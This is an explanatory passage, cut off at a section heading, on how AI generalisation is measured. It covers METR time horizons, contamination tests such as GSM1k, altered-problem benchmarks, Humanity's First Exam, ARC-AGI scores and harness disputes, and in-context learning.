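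In May 2026, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added tasks estimated to take people far longer. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If errors occurred at a constant rate per hour of human work, each doubling of the horizon would require halving that rate.

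However, errors do not occur so evenly. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a constant error rate and six attempts per task, fewer than one task in ten would give the same result every time. Success evidently depends a good deal on what a task involves, as well as on its length.

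Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a related problem when analysing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans about two to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Raising a system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

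The doubling time, or how long the longest horizon takes to double, is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treated the human times in different ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

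The growth in horizons is strong evidence against a fixed limit on how long a task language models can complete. It does not test length generalisation in the sense used by Tong and colleagues, because developers do not disclose how long their training tasks are. Models may be extrapolating to longer tasks, or developers may be training each new model on longer ones. Errors are also easier to correct in software, since an agent can run its code, see what fails and try again, so its mistakes need not accumulate as they do in the simple formula.

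Progress is harder to establish where nobody can check the answer automatically. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models had still improved on this task, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above" it for the newest ones. Newsroom America also says OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

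*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference may come from the extrapolation, since these ratios don't use METR's direct measurements. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while an employee often relies on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project.

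## Testing language models with altered versions of familiar problems

Longer problems are usually harder as well as unfamiliar, so failures on them can have several causes. Another kind of test keeps a problem's structure and difficulty, changes only its surface details, and compares the scores. A model that has learned a general method should do about equally well on every version.

Templates make such tests easy to produce. In the template below, a person buys x boxes of y pencils and gives away z pencils, so the answer is always x · y − z.

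| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Maya buys 6 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 15 pencils. How many does she have left? | 57 |
| New name | Tomasz buys 6 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 15 pencils. How many does he have left? | 57 |
| New name and numbers | Tomasz buys 8 boxes of 14 pencils and gives away 23 pencils. How many does he have left? | 89 |
| Irrelevant clause added | Tomasz buys 8 boxes of 14 pencils, five of which are slightly shorter than the rest, and gives away 23 pencils. How many does he have left? | 89 |

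A program can fill in the template thousands of times, as long as it leaves out impossible cases, such as someone giving away more pencils than they own. In the last version, the length of the pencils is irrelevant to the question. A model that tends to use every number in a problem might subtract the five and answer 84.

### Contamination and fresh copies of a test

A model may score highly on a well-known test because it can solve such problems, or because its training data contained the test questions or close copies of them. Researchers call the second case contamination. If a share s of the questions is contaminated, and the model has accuracy m on those and g on the rest, its score is

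s · m + (1 − s) · g

With s = 20%, m = 100% and g = 70%, the score is 76%. On new questions of the same kind and difficulty, it would be 70%.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) made this comparison for GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems from 2021. People wrote a new set of problems, GSM1k, without help from language models and matched its difficulty to that of GSM8K. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. Models that gave the text of GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger gaps between their two scores, which points to memorisation. Even models with large gaps solved many of the new problems, so they had not only memorised answers.

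GSM1k is designed to match the distribution of GSM8K, so it involves almost no distribution shift. A model that could solve only this narrow type of problem would do equally well on both sets. The gap between a model's scores on the two sets therefore measures contamination and reveals little about generalisation. Its reliability depends on how closely the sets match in difficulty and how many questions they contain. With 1,000 questions in each set and accuracy around 75%, the gap has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so a gap of less than about four points could easily be chance.

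### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a study from Apple, turned questions from GSM8K into templates like the one above. Scores varied between versions, and most models did worse on average than on the original questions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. When the researchers added an irrelevant clause that sounded relevant, every model's score fell, often steeply. Many errors came from using the clause's number in an unnecessary operation, such as a subtraction. The researchers suspected that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

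A drop in accuracy from original to altered questions can result from either contamination or weak generalisation. A model that had memorised the original answer would fail when the numbers changed, but so would a model whose method worked only for certain numbers. Comparing altered questions with and without an irrelevant clause is a cleaner test, because the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers to either.

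The smaller differences are hard to interpret for statistical reasons. Suppose each version of a test has 100 questions, and a model has an 80% chance of getting each one right. The standard deviation of its score is

√(0.8 · 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points, so the scores on 50 versions would typically range from about 71% to 89% by chance alone. The spread would be just as wide for a model that made no random errors but always failed on one in five sets of numbers for each template. Only the second model is sensitive to the numbers. Scores on whole versions cannot tell the two models apart, so a tester has to put the same question to the model many times.

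The original questions are also just one of many possible versions, and by chance they may be slightly easier than average. If so, every model will seem to get worse on the altered ones, so a decline across many models is weaker evidence than it looks. Randomly chosen numbers can also make the arithmetic harder than in the original.

Chance cannot plausibly explain the steep drops in accuracy when an irrelevant clause is added. However, people taking an exam often assume that every detail in a question matters, and if a model also treats every detail as relevant, its error is partly a misreading of the tester's intentions. These errors are still a practical problem because real requests contain many irrelevant details, and attackers can search automatically for the ones that reduce accuracy the most.

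### Counterfactual tasks

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks instead of their surface details. One task was addition in base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 46 + 35 is 82 instead of 81, because 6 + 5 makes one nine and two units. Other tasks used a programming language that numbered list items from one instead of zero, or a chess game in which knights and bishops had swapped starting places. GPT-4 did consistently worse under the altered rules than under the original ones, though usually better than chance.

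This design prevents contamination from raising the score on the altered task, because the memorised answer is usually wrong. A model that only recited would do well in base 10 and fail almost completely in base 9, while one with a fully general method would do equally well in both. The results fell in between, which suggests that the models had a partly general method that worked best in familiar conditions. To rule out misunderstanding, Wu and co-authors also tested the models on the new rule itself, for example by asking for the next number after a given one in base 9.

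Models did arithmetic better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. GPT-4 likewise decoded ciphers better when they were more common in training data. Most people would also be slower and less accurate in base 9 than in base 10, so a lower score in an unfamiliar base shows that the skill depends on practice, but not that the model lacks a general method.

These three studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Later researchers still alter familiar problems but repeat each question more often.

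### Alice's brothers and sisters

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, built a test around one short puzzle. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? Assuming all the children have the same parents, the answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers used four pairs of values for N and M, none above seven, so the arithmetic was always trivial.

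Each model answered each version at least 30 times, with three kinds of prompt. One encouraged the model to think carefully, one allowed only the final answer, and one specified only the format of the answer. GPT-4 got one version right almost every time and another almost never, and the pattern was similar for all three prompts. With 60 trials per version, the standard error of a success rate is at most 6.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a difference this large.

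The researchers then looked for simpler explanations by keeping the first sentence and changing the question:

| Question | Answer | Skill tested |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | basic family relations |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | choosing and doing an addition |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | counting Alice as a girl |

The models solved all versions of these control problems without large swings in accuracy. The last control is especially informative because it has the same answer as the original puzzle. The models could count Alice among the girls when asked directly, but often failed to when asked about her brother's sisters. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models did not reliably recognise that the versions had the same structure. This conclusion fits the results, but the controls cannot show why particular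 numbers raised or lowered accuracy.

A tester has to choose the numbers carefully. If Alice had three brothers and two sisters and the question were how many sisters each brother has, a model that repeated the number of brothers would give the right answer, three, for the wrong reason.

Ordinary language models often gave confident, plausible explanations for wrong answers. Reasoning models, including o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had clearly higher average scores, but their results still varied strongly between equivalent versions of these puzzles and related ones. Even a modest amount of training on written reasoning about other subjects raised a model's average without removing this variation. A better average therefore does not guarantee more consistent results, or vice versa. The named reasoning models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the study does not establish how newer ones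 behave.

Many of the tested models scored high on much harder standard benchmarks. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that contamination partly explains those scores, and they showed how easily it could affect their own test. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, failed the puzzle completely at first but did well on all its versions after fine-tuning on data from the puzzle. Once a template is public, a good score on it no longer shows whether a model has learned to generalise or has trained on the template.

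### Measures of repeated success

Let p be the probability that a model answers a particular prompt correctly on one attempt. If attempts are independent, the chances of at least one success and of unbroken success in k attempts are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.9 and k = 4, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 65.6%. Pass@k suits tasks where someone can check several answers and keep the best one, such as searching for a proof, while pass^k suits tasks where every answer is used without checking.

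Two models with the same average accuracy over a set of prompts can differ on both measures. A model with a 90% chance of success on every prompt has an average pass^4 of 65.6%. A model that always solves nine prompts in ten and never solves the tenth also has 90% accuracy on single attempts, but its average pass^4 and pass@4 are both 90%. The gap between the two measures therefore indicates how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency and how much from tasks it cannot do at all.

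### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that combines repeated attempts at a problem with altered versions of it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The name contrasts with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic.

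The main measure is family pass^4. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers, four for each of the four prompts, are correct. The researchers sampled six answers to each prompt and gave the models no web search or code. The two extra samples can make the estimate steadier. For example, if five of the six answers to a prompt are correct, four picked at random have a one in three chance of all being correct.

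The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and all five reached 100% on family pass@4, which measures whether a model can solve a family at least once. On family pass^4, they averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 80.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, outside the top five, reached 73.7%. The weakest model reached 18.6%. Yet every model for which Kelly and colleagues charted the share of families it could solve at least once scored 98.5% or higher on that measure, so the weaker models mostly lacked consistency, not the ability to find the answer.

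The leading models' errors were spread very unevenly. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of individual answers right. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every prompt, it would have answered all 16 prompts correctly in about 70% of families (0.978^16). It actually did so in 92.4%, so its errors must have clustered in a small number of families. If they all fell in the remaining 7.6%, its error rate there would have been about 29%.

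The family score cannot show whether a model did poorly on one variation or made occasional errors on all four. Both lower the score, but only the first resembles the sensitivity that Nezhurina and colleagues measured. Telling these cases apart would require the success rate on each prompt.

Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging positions, directions or paths in an image, and another 23% from miscounting objects. Images appeared in 316 of the 544 prompts (58%), but even allowing for this, wrong answers were at least about twice as frequent on prompts with images as on prompts with text alone. Longer reasoning before answering helped much less with visual errors than with errors on text and symbols, plausibly because a model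 that has misread an image reasons from a wrong description and cannot recover what it missed by reasoning longer.

### Selecting prompts that models have failed

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt for Humanity's First Exam only if at least one of five models made at least one error in four attempts. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Reviewers also had to agree that the prompt was simple and that failing it would look absurd. Models presumably fail everyday questions less often than these prompts, which were chosen partly because models had failed them.

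The filter keeps both difficult prompts and prompts that a model got wrong by chance. Five models each attempt a prompt four times, for 20 attempts in total. If the chance of error were 1% on each attempt, there would be an 18% chance of at least one error, which is enough to keep the prompt. The same five models would usually do better on such prompts if they were tested again. Some of the improvement from the panel to newer models could therefore come from how the prompts were selected.

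Selection can also distort comparisons between companies. All five models on the panel came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the filter selected for weaknesses in those companies' models. Another developer's model with different weaknesses might score better than it would on a neutral sample. Among the three companies, the distortion depends on whose models produced most of the selected failures.

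The researchers checked that people could answer the questions. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed prompt in the final set correctly, and that their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%. This is below the leading models' 96% to 98%, although the models' figures also include the variations. There is no human figure for 16 correct answers in a row. If people made independent errors at the raters' average rate, they would get all 16 right about 21% of the time, though human errors probably cluster too. The results are stronger evidence that models fail on different questions from people than that they are less reliable overall.

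The benchmark is better protected against contamination than a public test. Its seed prompts were new, and Google DeepMind has published only 112 of the 544 prompts and kept the rest private. Comparing future models' scores on the public and private prompts could reveal contamination, much as GSM1k did, as long as the two groups are equally difficult.

### Whether one shift test predicts another

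A developer cannot test every possible change to a problem, so it would help if robustness to one change predicted robustness to others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined this for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, on examples from one dataset and tested them on seven others, some of which were built to expose reliance on superficial cues.

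The table gives the percentage accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on 128 examples from the SNLI dataset. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ordinary test) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

A researcher who used only MNLI would have found that both models generalised well. One who used only SciTail would have preferred OPT, and one who used only PAWS would have concluded that OPT had learned nothing transferable.

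Shift tests can also seem to agree merely because a model that is better at the task does better on all of them. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured accuracy at many points during training and fitted a curve that predicted each shifted score from the ordinary score at the same point. They then took the residual

e = actual shifted score − predicted shifted score

If the curve predicts 60% on a shift test and the model scores 65%, the residual is 5 points. The correlation between residuals on two tests shows whether models that score higher than predicted on one also tend to do so on the other.

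The correlations between tests followed no general pattern. Some pairs had a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The correlations did not become consistently stronger in larger models, and they did not clearly depend on the training dataset. This suggests that a model's good results on maths problems with new names and numbers may be a poor guide to how it handles irrelevant clauses or unusual number bases, so a tester would have to try each separately.

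That is an extrapolation, however, because the study covered only one task and models of up to about 32 billion parameters. Boglioni and colleagues also could not determine whether the models' pretraining data included the test sets. The residuals track a model through its training, but a user choosing between finished models needs to know whether the one that does better on one shift test will also do better on another. A larger or better-trained model might do better on both, and the method deliberately removes much of that effect. The raw scores in the table show that even finished models can rank differently from one test to another.

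## Testing with new tasks: the ARC-AGI benchmarks

Changing the names or numbers in a problem doesn't change its underlying rule. To test whether a model can work out a rule it has never seen, a tester has to invent a new rule for every task, give just enough information to infer it, and keep the tasks away from developers. The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI benchmarks. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he started with Mike Knoop, now runs the series. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

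### Grid puzzles

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. In this invented example, digits stand for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
2 0 0     0 0 0      0 3 0     0 0 0      4 0 0
0 0 3  →  0 0 0      0 3 0  →  0 3 0      0 0 5  →  ?
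0 0 0     2 0 3      0 0 2     0 3 2      0 5 0
```

Coloured cells drop to the bottom of their columns, so the answer has 4 5 5 in the bottom row and nothing above it. Colours 4 and 5 appear in neither example, so a solver that had tied the rule to particular colours would fail. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and their rules are usually harder to spot.

Every task follows a different logic, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition. The tasks assume only concepts that children typically acquire before age four, such as objects and simple counting, so knowledge of facts or language gives no advantage.

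Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's early reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes a hidden set of 100 puzzles used to check for overfitting. Chollet called the result a surprising and important step, and noted that OpenAI had trained the system on the benchmark's public training set (quoted in Willison, 2024). ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that need several steps of reasoning and take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The best competition entry that year solved 24%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5%.

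The foundation came to doubt what such scores measured. Its technical paper on the third benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning, until millions of synthetic puzzles covered nearly every kind of rule. Hiding the test set doesn't protect against this if the hidden puzzles come from the same distribution as the public ones. The foundation thinks this happened, whether or not developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC-AGI uses those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. Gemini 3 had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC-AGI data, though this doesn't show how much the data raised its score.

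### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It replaced the puzzles with turn-based games that have "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). On each turn, the agent receives one or more grids of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. It then presses one of up to five keys, undoes its last move or clicks on a cell. It has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply what it has learned to later levels, which combine these lessons in harder ways.

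The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also checked that each game was new, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Random play was not supposed to beat any level more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for the deliberately easy first levels.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation uses another 55, called "semi-private", to test commercial models through the developers' servers, and keeps the last 55 fully private for the annual competition. The hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones, so practising on the public set should help less than it did with the puzzles.

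ARC Prize acknowledges in its testing policy that sending games to a company's servers carries some risk of a leak, and it asks developers to agree not to retain the data. When Anthropic's terms for Claude Fable 5 required retention, ARC Prize declined to run its hidden tests on the model, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. ARC Prize has since published the model's scores on the two older benchmarks.

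Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The statement that humans score 100% is based on this rule, so it means that at least two testers finished each game, not that a typical person would finish them all. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The rule also selects games that suit people, much as Google DeepMind's filter for Humanity's First Exam selected prompts that at least one model got wrong.

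### Scoring by number of actions

An agent that tries everything will eventually stumble on some solutions, so the score depends on how many actions it takes. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the testers who completed it. If the baseline is h and the agent takes a actions, its score for the level is

(h / a)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a game of five levels. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

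Suppose an agent finishes three levels of such a game:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | unfinished | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not reached | 0% | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 3.03 out of a possible 15, so the agent scores 20.2% for the game. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

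Very different performances can produce the same score. An agent that completes all five levels with twice as many actions as the baseline on each scores 25%, and so does one that completes only three levels with 26% more actions than the baseline on each.

### Scores from March to December 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok-4.20 with 0.10%. Claude Opus 4.8 later raised the record to about 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose very quickly.

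The table shows results on the semi-private games for two versions of the harness, the software that supplies a model's inputs and memory during the test. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model keep its own notes. The provider adapter uses the company's own features for managing memory, and the foundation began reporting its results separately in September.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
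|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* confirms the 100% for GPT-6.2. The standard scores in the last three rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but it is presumably the adapter, since the standard score is lower. Each of the 55 games accounts for 1.8 percentage points, and the foundation reports a single run instead of an average, so the differences between the top adapter scores mean very little.

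Competition entries had to run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. On the private ARC-AGI-3 games, the company Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another highly ranked entry, which scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. It used an open language model that wrote rules and failed hypotheses into files as it played, with no training on the test games.

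### What 160 replays revealed

Every ARC-AGI-3 run records the agent's moves, so researchers can study why an agent got its score. Before the large gains in July, the foundation studied 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* groups the failures into three types.

The most common failure was "true local effect, false world model", in which a model identified what an action did but could not fit this into an account of the whole game. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint. It never inferred that it should use them together to reproduce the pattern in the corner of the screen.

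In the type of failure called "wrong level of abstraction from training data", the models mistook a new game for a familiar one, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching key combinations as Breakout and wasted its moves testing that idea. The video models made a similar mistake when they matched new scenes to training examples by colour, although here the model could have tested its guess and given it up.

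The third type was "solved the level, didn't learn the game". Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions with the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. That level could be solved despite the error. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept the same theory and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it with confidence, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but kept considering others. ARC Prize describes the first tendency as wrong compression and the second as a failure to compress.

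Coding agents did much of the analysis by comparing the models' reasoning with a written solution to each game, and a person then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so its reasoning traces came from a separate mode that prompted it to explain its reasoning. These traces may not match how it reasoned when it got its official score.

Models described games differently after the summer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated some games into algebraic notation and formulated its own equations for reflections. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's president Greg Kamradt reports that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. Astra needed fewer actions than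 the median human tester on 96% of levels. Earlier models had failed to produce short, correct rules, so this ability plausibly explains the higher scores, though the replays cannot show how Astra acquired it.

### The dispute over harnesses

In late July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the benchmark had hidden part of its models' ability. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

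OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings from its own products, one that kept the model's reasoning between moves and one that summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the official harness, which discarded it, had in effect added a distribution shift. That shift may also have contributed to some of the failures in the replays. A model that has to work out the game again before every move would probably keep changing its interpretation of what kind of game it is, as GPT-5.5 did.

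The foundation wanted a common setup because a harness can contain its designers' solutions. To demonstrate this, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Less obvious help can also make scores misleading. Researchers at Duke University designed a harness around three public games, and the foundation then tested it on the others. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The model could read the grids and play well with the right strategy, but the strategy did not carry over, so a high score would have reflected the researchers' insight as much as the model's.

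ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, which won a mid-year stage of the competition, found that hand-crafted tools made its model worse.

In a reply to OpenAI quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that a company offers to all its customers. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

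The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra. Under the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. Runs with the adapter cost under $20,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $48,000 for the standard runs.

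The choice of harness can change which model scores higher. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points under the standard harness but trails it slightly with the adapters. The standard score depends partly on how well a model selects what to write down, a useful skill but a different one from working out a game. Human testers could remember their thoughts between moves, so the adapters arguably match the conditions behind the human baseline more closely. The standard harness is better for comparing models without their makers' software, so the foundation's current practice of publishing both scores seems right.

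### Early scores, targeted training and real adaptation

The March scores below 1% understated what the models could do. The scoring squares efficiency and gives early levels little weight, which pushes weak performances close to zero. An agent that completed only the first level of every five-level game, using three times as many actions as a human, would score 0.7%. OpenAI's experiment suggests that the harness also lowered some of the early scores.

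But the models did improve greatly. The widely repeated comparison between 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra uses scores from two different harnesses, as TNW points out. Under the standard harness alone, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

Targeted training could account for part of this rise. By September, developers had had the public games for more than five months and could have generated many similar ones to train on. The foundation had warned of this, and developers do not disclose enough about their training data to show whether it happened. One reason to suspect it is that Astra's gains were uneven. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. However, the index may give little weight to exploring and learning rules, in which case a real improvement in those skills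 would hardly affect the score.

Heavy practice on similar games would make the format and common mechanics familiar, but an agent would still have to discover the rules of a hidden game. An agent that does this in fewer moves than most people has little room for trial and error. So unless the games leaked, the September scores are good evidence that models can adapt to new rules within a known format.

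The foundation looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games, but the comparison has become hard to interpret because the foundation originally described the public games as the easier set and now describes them as the harder one. The competition provides better evidence. Its fully private games never reach a model company's servers, so Tufa Labs' 72.56% on them is hard to explain by a leak. But teams could prepare specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so their results are weak evidence of how a model would handle a format that nobody had prepared it for.

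A model's score on one ARC-AGI format has been a poor guide to its score on another. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 7.8% on the games, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on the puzzles and 72.4% on the games. Differences in harness may explain some of this contrast, but the contrast is consistent with what Boglioni and colleagues found for sentence pairs. The foundation declined to call Astra's result AGI.

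Each version of the benchmark has also lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 at most 15 months and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. It is meant to test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

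## Adaptation from a few examples

The ARC puzzles and games require a system to learn a new rule from a handful of examples or moves. A language model can do this by reading examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Software can also update the weights on the examples just before the model answers. Or a developer can train the model beforehand on many small learning problems, so that it gets better at learning from examples.

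### In-context learning as inference

After the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continued "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Nobody had explicitly trained it to learn from lists of examples. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace the ability to ordinary next-token prediction. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to work out what kind of document it is, such as a short biography. They call this hidden property a concept. Given a list of examples, the model infers which concept they share and continues accordingly:

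p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts. Each example sharpens the second factor. Suppose every line in the list is five times as probable under "name, then nationality" as under "name, then profession", and that both concepts were equally likely at the start. After four lines, the odds are 5⁴, or 625 to one.

Such prompts are strange text, since a biography does not normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the inference still succeeds with enough examples, provided that each example gives more information about the concept than the odd format obscures. The proof assumes that the model fits its pretraining distribution exactly. This assumption seems to matter, because Reizinger and colleagues construct a nearly perfect model that fails to learn from its prompt. The proof also assumes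 that the concept occurs in the pretraining data. In-context learning would then amount to recognising a known task, so the proof does not explain how a model could handle a new one.

### The task-diversity threshold

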